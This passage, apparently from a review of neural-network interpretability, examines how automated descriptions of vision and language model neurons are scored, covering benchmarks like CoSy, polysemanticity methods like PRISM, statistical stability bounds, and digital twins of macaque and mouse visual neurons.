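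The other step corrects for workers' mistakes. Workers gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time, so most "yes" answers for rare concepts would be wrong. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, a single worker would correctly mark about 43 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimate, so that a lone "yes" counts for little when SigLIP's estimate is low.

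Across 100 neurons from each of two networks, the average correlation was 0.19 for Linear Explanations, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for INVERT, DnD and MAIA. Linear Explanations is a 2024 method that can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, although here it was limited to one. Its lead on this measure is unsurprising, because it is the only method of the five that selects labels to fit the whole range of activations.

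SigLIP may have biased the scores toward the winning method, Linear Explanations, because it supplied that method's labels and also helped with the scoring. But Linear Explanations still came first on both networks when the Bayesian step excluded SigLIP's estimates. The order of the other methods is less certain. Without those estimates, DnD scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50 (0.158 to 0.150) but much lower on the vision transformer (0.067 to 0.123).

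All these correlations are low. Even a correlation of 0.19 means the description accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in activation, although workers' mistakes must have lowered the figure. Correlations from different studies are hard to compare. When SigLIP alone supplied the labels, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.190 on the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 in *Beyond Top Activations*, but Zaigrajew and colleagues report only 0.033 for the same method and layer. Different word lists, or different ways of turning SigLIP's output into a label, might explain the gap.

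### CoSy and generated images

A cheaper alternative is to generate the images that a description calls for. *CoSy*, the benchmark that Zaigrajew and colleagues used for LINE, does this in three steps:

1. A text-to-image model, normally Stable Diffusion XL, generates images from the description.
2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the program records the neuron's activations for both.
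3. AUC and MAD compare the two sets of activations.

With activations $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the generated images and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the photographs, the scores are

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sigma_a}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_a$, the standard deviation over the photographs, allows comparisons between neurons with different ranges.

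*CoSy* checked its scores on last-layer neurons in four ImageNet classifiers. The right class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a randomly chosen name had between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated images of a class activated its neuron only slightly more than real photographs did. The scores therefore separate right labels from completely wrong ones, but that is an easy distinction, and the check doesn't show whether they can detect labels that are somewhat too narrow or too broad.

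In *CoSy*'s own comparison, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect scored well, while MILAN often did little better than chance. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, their AUCs were 0.96, 0.95 and 0.44 respectively. INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses labels to maximise it, and on MAD it scored below CLIP-Dissect for this network. MILAN has a disadvantage because it produces phrases like "white areas", which a text-to-image model handles badly. *CoSy* attributes this partly to the phrases themselves, arguing that a description should be easy to understand. But readers can understand "white areas", and it would be the correct description of a neuron that responds to white areas.

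AUC and MAD suit this task because they are insensitive to missing labels. A control photograph counts as not showing the concept because no one generated it from that prompt. If the description is "dog", some of the control photographs will contain dogs, so the concept vector is missing labels from the start. A measure that is sensitive to missing labels would give correct descriptions lower scores. Only insensitive measures work here, but they fail the check for descriptions that are too narrow.

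For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 for any image that shows eyes or wheels and 0 for everything else. Among 10,000 control photographs, 200 show eyes, another 200 show wheels, and 9,600 show neither. A method labels the neuron "eyes", and the generator makes 50 good pictures of eyes, all with an activation of 1. Each picture has a higher activation than the 9,600 photographs that show neither and the same activation as the other 400, so *CoSy*'s AUC is 0.96. The MAD is $(1 - 0.04)/0.196 = 4.9$.

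The complete description, "eyes or wheels", gets the same scores if the generator works as intended. This table also shows the two descriptions' scores on the photographs, using correct labels.

| Measure | "eyes" | "eyes or wheels" |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, generated images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MAD, generated images | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Precision, photographs | 1 | 1 |
| Recall, photographs | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU, photographs | 0.5 | 1 |
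| Correlation, photographs | 0.70 | 1 |

If the neuron responded slightly more strongly to eyes than to wheels, "eyes" would have a higher MAD than "eyes or wheels". The same would happen if the generator produced poor images for "eyes or wheels", which seems likely. A method that searches for the highest score would then choose "eyes" and omit wheels.

This bias affects every test in which generated images are the only evidence for the concept, including SIEVE's activation rate and the percentile test that Lad and colleagues applied to their models of macaque neurons. Generated images are good evidence about precision, since they show whether things that fit the description activate the neuron. Measuring recall requires starting from inputs that activate the neuron and checking whether the description covers them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest calculating F1 using precision from generated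 images and recall from human ratings of top-activating images. For the neuron above, "eyes" would score 0.67 and "eyes or wheels" 1.

### When the method and the test share a generator

LINE searches for labels whose Stable Diffusion XL images activate the neuron strongly, and CoSy scores the labels with images from the same model. A label could therefore score well because of something the model tends to add to its images. If every image it generated for "barn" included a sunset, LINE might label a sunset neuron "barn" and CoSy might give that label a high score.

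To measure the effect of sharing an image generator with *CoSy*, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different one, FLUX.1, and left *CoSy* unchanged. LINE's overall AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods on both measures, scored 0.84 and 2.74. Sharing a generator seems to account for about a fifth of LINE's lead in AUC and a third of its lead in MAD. The correlation with activations on photographs, which involves no generated images, hardly changed.

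On 100 neurons, the best images from FLUX.1 and the other generator activated the neurons about equally strongly, with no statistically significant difference. The fall in *CoSy*'s scores therefore probably comes from the mismatch between generators, not from FLUX.1 being worse for this purpose.

LINE still has an advantage after the swap, because it maximises activation on generated images, which is nearly what *CoSy* measures. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC and MAD fail some sanity checks and that, across neurons, both scores are only weakly related to correlation. They suggest that later versions of LINE might do better by searching for labels with a measure that passes those checks.

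### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

Language model researchers ran into the same problem earlier. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. To score a description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment in ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

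Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which put them among the best 0.6 per cent. They had GPT-3.5 write phrases that fitted each description, placed these in sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and on part of "Philadelphia", but not on "Thursday".

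Among these 300 neurons, GPT-4's score did not predict the F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain how a high score can hide errors. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so they fit the description. The error can show up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5 per cent. The description will therefore almost certainly get a perfect score, even though its precision is only one half.

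Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed that this holds generally. Ordinary correlation passes both of their checks, but correlation calculated on a mix of top and random inputs fails the check for descriptions that are too broad. On neurons with known functions, the mixed-input version's success was 0.66, lower than even recall's. Oversampling the top inputs is harmless only if the calculation corrects for it, as the weights in *Beyond Top Activations* do.

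Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's behaviour in ways that match their descriptions. For example, GPT-2 XL reliably continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a group of neurons carries the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by how well their activation tracked the relevant words had far more effect, and in the first layer a fifth of the neurons could account for 80 per cent of the effect. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

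The swaps show that such descriptions are a poor guide for anyone who wants to edit a model, but they don't alone show that the descriptions were false. The descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what happens next, and a network may store the same information in hundreds of neurons, so that changing a few has no effect.

These results concern GPT-4 and a scoring method from 2023, and practice has since improved in some respects. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes language-model neurons that respond to several things, scores descriptions by Pearson correlation on held-out text.

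*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a different concern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. A language model described the features, and the score was how well it could use a description to tell whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature. Among the larger models, trained and randomized versions received similar scores.

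The descriptions could still be correct, because the features of the random copies tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment, which is easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they were more abstract. A high score therefore shows that a description fits, but not that the network has learned anything interesting. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting scores for a randomised network alongside those for the trained one.

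### What a sound evaluation needs

Given these results, an evaluation should use inputs that played no part in producing the description, include many inputs that don't activate the neuron, and use a measure that passes both sanity checks. Few studies of vision neurons meet all three requirements. *CoSy*'s comparison used training images to produce the descriptions and validation images as controls, but its measures fail a sanity check. *Beyond Top Activations* used correlation over the whole range of activations, but most of the methods it compared had chosen their descriptions using the same ImageNet validation images. This overlap probably matters little for a single word chosen with 50,000 images, but it may slightly help Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the activations on those images.

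For the wheel neuron, a researcher could write the description from half of the photographs and test it on the other half. She would sample test photographs from the whole range of activations, have people mark which ones show wheels, and calculate the correlation between those marks and the activations, weighted to correct for the sampling. Then she would do the same for "spokes spreading from a centre". If the two descriptions scored about the same, she would have to add pictures that fit only one of them, such as a spider's web, and look at the pictures to confirm that they show what she intended.

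## Neurons with several meanings and descriptions that change with the data

The description "wheels" could pass a test on held-out photographs and still mislead, because the neuron may also respond to something unrelated. If the held-out photographs come from the same collection as the rest, the test also can't show whether the description would hold for a different collection.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

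Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons. A layer of 100 neurons can have only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but many more if they may overlap a little. In this invented example, two neurons represent three concepts.

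| Image shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Tree | 0 | −1 |

A neuron in the next layer can detect cats by adding 0.87 times the activation of neuron 1 to 0.5 times that of neuron 2. The sum is about 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a tree, and networks commonly set negative values to zero. If a cat and a car appear together, the sum is only 0.5, so this works best when the concepts rarely occur together.

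Neuron 2 responds equally to cats and cars. "Cats or cars" describes its positive activations correctly, but later layers need not use that combination. The description "cats" alone would do well on generated images, as "eyes" did for the neuron that responded to eyes or wheels.

### PRISM: five descriptions per neuron

One remedy is to allow more than one description. SIEVE labels each cluster of a neuron's top images separately, while LINE keeps the runners-up on its scoreboard but reports only the winner. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give every neuron five descriptions and measure how much they differ. Their method works on language models:

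1. PRISM runs excerpts of web text through the model, each 512 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. It samples 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1 per cent.
2. An embedding model places similar excerpts close together, and the k-means algorithm sorts them into five clusters.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active words in brackets, and writes a description of what they share.

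The 1,000 excerpts cover a wider range of activations than a top 15 does, so a second meaning with slightly weaker responses is more likely to appear. PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a neuron with one meaning. To identify polysemantic neurons, it calculates the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the five descriptions, and a low average indicates several meanings. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, almost all five descriptions mention units of time. Another, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

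The clusters group excerpts by their overall content, though, rather than by the words that activated the neuron. A neuron that responds to "a" could end up with one cluster about cooking and another about law, and would look polysemantic unless Gemini's descriptions identified the shared word. One of the researchers labelled the clusters of six neurons and rated how varied they were, without seeing Gemini's descriptions. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's score, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one rater and six neurons.

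Kopf and colleagues adapted the *CoSy* benchmark to score the descriptions. A language model writes texts that fit a description, and AUC measures how well the neuron's activations separate these texts from ordinary text. The last column shows earlier methods that give one description per neuron. For GPT-2 XL, the earlier descriptions are the ones GPT-4 produced in 2023.

| What PRISM described | Best of five | Average of five | Single description |
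|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The "best of five" column gives PRISM five attempts and GPT-4 one, which by itself raises PRISM's score. In a control experiment, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions taken from other neurons. The average AUC was 0.52, close to guessing, but the best of five still reached 0.65, matching GPT-4's real descriptions. PRISM's own best of five reached 0.85, well above the control, so at least one of the five is usually informative, but its average description is no better than GPT-4's single one.

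The five descriptions together are meant to cover more of what activates the neuron than one would, but neither column measures this. A better test would be to collect new texts that activate the neuron and count how many fit at least one description.

Kopf and colleagues also conclude that neurons are easier to describe reliably than the features of sparse autoencoders. The comparison is weak because the neurons and features come from different models. Their AUC formula also counts ties as losses. Autoencoder features are zero on most text, and a feature's score falls whenever it is zero on both a generated text and an ordinary one. That could explain the Gemma features' average AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

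### One BERT neuron, three meanings

Descriptions can also change with the probing dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that represents each sentence by 768 numbers in its final layer, and treated each number as a neuron. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia passages that most activated it described historical events and began with a date. The sentences from novels that most activated it described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

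Each set has a clear theme, so a researcher with only one of the datasets would have had little reason to doubt that the theme described the neuron. Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

The annotators also looked at sets of ten random sentences and at the top ten sentences for random directions, which are random weighted sums of the 768 numbers. They did not know which sets contained random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of those with random sentences. A clear theme among a neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that BERT used that neuron for anything in particular, since random directions showed patterns about as often.

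This differs from what Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet, where random mixtures of neurons matched far fewer concepts than the neurons themselves. Both the networks and the tests differ. Network Dissection compares a neuron with a concept over the whole dataset, while the annotators in the BERT study saw only the top ten sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons for the illusion. First, the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's sentence space, and a simple classifier can usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a subject, whatever the direction represents. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. The most generous annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest reported 0.56.

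Neurons kept some of their meaning when the dataset changed. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs in any one dataset, but only 1.9 per cent in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce.

A vision network can have the same problem. Describe-and-Dissect, for example, gave neurons in a satellite-image network the description "fishing" based on a probing dataset of mostly everyday photographs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

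### How far to trust a score from a sample

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the description of a neuron as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training starts with a concept, such as "dog", and searches for a network that matches it on the training data, while neuron description starts with a neuron and searches for a concept that matches it on the probing data. Statisticians have long studied how far a network's score on its training data can differ from its score on new data, and the same mathematics applies to descriptions.

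Let $s(c)$ be the similarity between the neuron and concept $c$ over all the images that the dataset could have contained, and let $\hat{s}(c)$ be the similarity measured on the $n$ images that it does contain. For any single concept, suppose that the two differ by more than $r(\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. For a list $C$ of concepts, the main theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

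$$\max_{c \in C}\,\big|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)\big| \;\le\; r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The proof divides the permitted chance of error equally among the concepts, so the total cannot exceed $\delta$. The true similarity of the chosen concept is therefore at most $2r(\delta/|C|)$ below that of the best concept on the list.

The size of $r$ depends on the measure. For accuracy and AUC, it is

$$r_{\text{acc}}(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad r_{\text{AUC}}(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

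where $\rho$ is the share of images that show the concept. For IoU, the formula is the one for accuracy, but $n$ counts only the images that show the concept or activate the neuron. This table applies the formulas to 50,000 images and CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 words, with a 95 per cent guarantee.

| Measure | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.012 |
| IoU, neuron active on 5% of images | 0.052 |
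| AUC, concept in 5% of images | 0.053 |
| AUC, concept in 0.1% of images | 0.37 |

The last row describes a typical ImageNet class, with 50 pictures among 50,000. An error of 0.37 makes the guarantee worthless, because useful AUCs lie between 0.5 and 1. But these errors are worst cases, and in a test with real ImageNet images and last-layer neurons, AUC became accurate much faster than in simulations with a rare concept.

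Accuracy has the tightest bound and converged fastest in the simulations, but it is a bad measure because it fails both of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks. The theorem guarantees that a sample gives nearly the right value of a measure, even if the measure is a bad one.

It also assumes that the list of concepts is finite, which is true for CLIP-Dissect but not for a method that writes a new phrase from the top images. It further assumes that the probing images are independent random draws from the population that the conclusion is about. This second assumption matters even when samples are large. Each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' datasets had at least 58,000 sentences, so sampling error was probably small, but neuron 221 still had a different theme in three of them.

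### Resampling the images

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 new datasets from the probing dataset, each of the same size as the original and sampled with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all. They then run the labelling method on each dataset and count how often each label comes up. For CLIP-Dissect, this adds only about 30 per cent to the running time, because the activations need to be computed just once.

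Each cell of this table shows how often the most common label came up, followed by how many labels it took to cover 90 per cent of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% / 3.1 | 79.2% / 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% / 5.9 | 91.3% / 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% / 5.6 | 27.8% / 7.0 |

On the vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent label for a neuron appeared in only about half of the runs. Some of the competing labels may be near-synonyms, which matter less than real differences in meaning. Larger datasets help. For one ResNet-50 neuron, CLIP-Dissect's labels changed from "merchandising" and "slogan" to "signage" as the number of images grew.

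Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one, adding the most common labels until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other label's by some margin $\Delta$. The margin has to be large. With Broden's 1,198 concepts and a neuron active on 2,500 images, a margin of 0.1 in IoU keeps the chance of error in a single run below 1 per cent, but a margin of 0.05 gives no guarantee. The margin for a hidden neuron is unknown. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative probing dataset would skew all of them.

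Even without the theorem, the counts help identify unreliable labels, such as one that appears in only a third of the runs. But a stable label can still be wrong. If a program labelled every neuron "depictions", its labels would be perfectly stable. Resampling also can't add pictures that the dataset lacks, such as the spider's web that would distinguish "wheels" from "spokes".

### Are single neurons the right thing to describe?

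If superposition is common, better descriptions of neurons won't help much, because the meaningful units are directions. This is the argument for sparse autoencoders, whose features are such directions. Some evidence for it comes from vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the weighted sums of neurons that capture most of the variation in activity, and finds the components both more complete and easier to interpret. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' result, since neurons can be easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons but harder to interpret than well-chosen ones.

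In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) tested how easily autoencoder features from three vision models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, can be described. They cut each image into 16 squares and had a captioner describe every square. A language model from Google's Gemma family read the captions and activations for a feature's five top-activating images and proposed a concept. It then used the concept to predict the feature's activation on the squares of ten other images, five top-activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

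Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the vision model, the dataset and the type of autoencoder. Shuffling the captions brought the score to about zero, so the score depends on how the captions are matched. In a small study with two features, the scores for individual images correlated at 0.62 with those of human volunteers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. The scores did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures of autoencoder quality.

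These results are discouraging for anyone who expects autoencoder features to have obvious names. Chiaburu and colleagues scored only the features, so the results don't show that neurons are better. The captioner may also be responsible for some low scores, since a caption of one sixteenth of a photograph loses a lot of information. Mixing top and random images also makes correlation insensitive to descriptions that are too broad, as with GPT-4's scores for GPT-2.

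In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. On this view, neurons never mixed unrelated meanings as much as they seemed to, and the classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 had been misread. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, rather than combining unrelated things.

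Cammarata also examined language models, mainly Qwen3-32B, and estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If one concept drives a neuron's activation up and another drives it down, the neuron therefore counts as two poles with one job each. Similarly, one feature can excite a biological neuron and another can suppress it. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

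Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one meaning. One neuron detected the letters "iy" at the start of training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as natural growth from a single meaning, but PRISM, which compares the wording of descriptions, might well count several meanings. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations are included, and a description that fits only the strong ones would score lower on a correlation over all inputs.

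Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one function or one that is far more important than the rest, though they accept that some are truly polysemantic. Given only a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Using random text as the alternative makes this an easy test, like telling the right class name from a random one.

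They also switched off the weakest 92 per cent of activations in the model's specialised blocks, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron's description is correct, that is a very long list to read. These counts do not bear directly on the 90 per cent estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Sparse autoencoders may not shorten the list, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in models such as Llama 3.1 8B are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

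Shone and Dunlap (2026) described neurons by what they contribute to a language model's output as well as by what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026. When active, each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" to the output both times, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An earlier automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

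Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron responds to two unrelated questions, so a description of its selectivity would have to list both, but its effect can be described in one word. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

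All the methods in the earlier sections describe only what activates a neuron, so they would probably have missed "John". Anyone with a copy of the network can also read the neuron's output vector. A recording of a brain cell includes its responses to images but no output vector.

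## Digital twins: querying a model in place of a recorded neuron

The methods for artificial neurons also depend on conditions that don't hold in a brain. LINE can generate new images indefinitely, and an artificial neuron will have the same activation for the same image a year later. Experimenters can test a neuron in a living animal only while they are recording it. Its spike count varies between presentations of the same image, and they may not be able to find it again the next day. Neuroscientists therefore run many of their experiments on an encoding model fitted to the recordings, which they call a digital twin if it is accurate enough to stand in for the neuron.

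### How long 1.2 million images would take

Lad and colleagues chose each neuron's top images from 1.2 million photographs. Showing a monkey every photograph once, for half a second each, would take about 167 hours, or almost a week without a break.

Real experiments can show images quickly, but only for a limited time each day. The twins that Lad and colleagues used come from *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, final version November 2026). In that study, monkeys looked at a grey screen for 300 milliseconds and then at 15 images for 120 milliseconds each, so a trial lasted 2.1 seconds. Showing 1.2 million images at that pace would take 47 hours of steady gaze. But a monkey completed at most 1,400 trials a day, which is 49 minutes of looking and about 20,000 images. Showing every image once would therefore take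 60 days, and showing each 20 times to average out the noise would take more than three years. The experimenters reinserted the electrodes for each session, so they would have lost the neurons long before then.

### Building a twin

Twenty thousand noisy responses are too few to fit a large network from scratch to one neuron. Most twins of macaque neurons therefore start from a network that has already learned to classify photographs. This shared core turns an image into a grid of features. A small readout for each neuron then learns which position in the grid to use and how to weight the features there. For neuron $k$ and image $x$, the predicted response is

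$$\hat r_k(x) = g\big(w_k \cdot \Phi(x)_{u_k} + b_k\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the core's grid of features and $u_k$ is the position that corresponds to the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to. The vector $w_k$ holds the weights, $b_k$ is a constant, and $g$ keeps the prediction positive.

Karantzas and colleagues selected 24,075 ImageNet photographs. They used 19,200 to fit the model, 75 to test it and the rest to decide when to stop fitting. For V4, the core was the middle of a ResNet-50, which they left unchanged. For V1, they used an early stage of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and also adjusted it to the recordings.

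A V4 twin is therefore a weighted mixture of features learned for image classification. If a neuron responds to something the classifier has no feature for, the twin will miss it, much as CLIP-Dissect misses whatever CLIP can't recognise.

A twin's fitted parameters also need careful interpretation. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that the readout positions in a mouse twin were closer to the centre of the monitor than the receptive fields measured in the animal by the classical method. When the researchers applied the classical method to the twin's predictions, the receptive field centres closely matched the animal's, so the predictions were sound even though the readout positions appeared to be off.

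### Trial noise and the limit on accuracy

Let $V_s$ be the variance in a neuron's response that comes from differences between images, and $V_n$ the variance between repeats of the same image. A perfect model of the neuron's average behaviour still can't predict $V_n$. If the experimenter averages $n$ repeats, the highest correlation the model can reach is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V_s}{V_s + V_n/n}}$$

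Willeke and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, found that the image explained about a third of the variance in V4 responses on average, so $V_n$ is about twice $V_s$. A perfect model of such a neuron would reach a correlation of only 0.58 with single trials. It would reach 0.95 with the average of 20 repeats, so any lower correlation must be due to the model. Researchers therefore judge twins against the average of repeated trials. In the recordings by Karantzas and colleagues, each test image appeared 20 to 50 times.

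Willeke and colleagues' model reached an average correlation of 0.43. That is far below the ceiling, which already allows for noise, so the model misses much of what these neurons do.

Karantzas and colleagues kept only neurons whose twin had a correlation above 0.4, which left 98 per cent of the V1 neurons and 52 per cent of those in V4. This threshold is lenient, since a twin with a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16 per cent of the variance in the neuron's average responses. The researchers suggest that V4 twins do worse because V4 neurons have more complex selectivity and because the models lack context. In the V4 recordings, the monkeys saw images that filled the screen, but the model received only a central crop. The model also did not account for the previous image, although the images followed one another without a gap.

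### Inception loops in mice

A twin can predict responses to photographs well and still fail on unusual images. The most direct check is to design an image with the twin and then show it to the neuron. *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (Walker, Sinz et al., 2019) introduced this procedure for mouse V1.

On the first day, the team recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice with a microscope that detects neural activity as fluorescence. Each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times. Overnight, the team trained a network on these recordings alone, without a pretrained core. The network also accounted for eye position, pupil size and running, because a mouse's responses vary with its state. To create a neuron's most exciting input (MEI), the team then started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise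 the neuron's predicted response. Over the next days, they relocated the same cells with three-dimensional scans, checked the match by comparing responses to repeated photographs, and showed the mice the MEIs.

Walker and Sinz estimated the noise ceiling by predicting each trial from the average of the other nine trials with the same image. Their network reached 77.8 per cent of this estimate. An average of nine trials is a little noisy, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher.

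This table compares each neuron's recorded response to its MEI with its response to a control image. The last three rows come from one mouse.

| Control image | MEI stronger | Significantly stronger | Control significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred pattern of a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new photographs, masked to the MEI's size | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
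| The same photograph, unmasked | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and they clearly outperformed the Gabor patches that textbooks would predict at driving the neurons. The twin had therefore captured properties of these cells that the standard Gabor model leaves out. The margin over the best photographs was smaller, so a well-chosen photograph comes close to the best image an optimiser can make. This supports methods that rely on top-activating images.

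These neurons were not typical, however. The team chose cells with reliable responses that both models predicted fairly well, then kept those for which the network most outperformed the linear model. This choice favours the MEI in the first row of the table, and none of the rows shows how the method performs on poorly predicted cells.

A single MEI also can't show how much an image can change before the neuron stops responding. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) extended inception loops to that question, again by showing the designed images to the modeled neurons.

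### Checks in macaque V4

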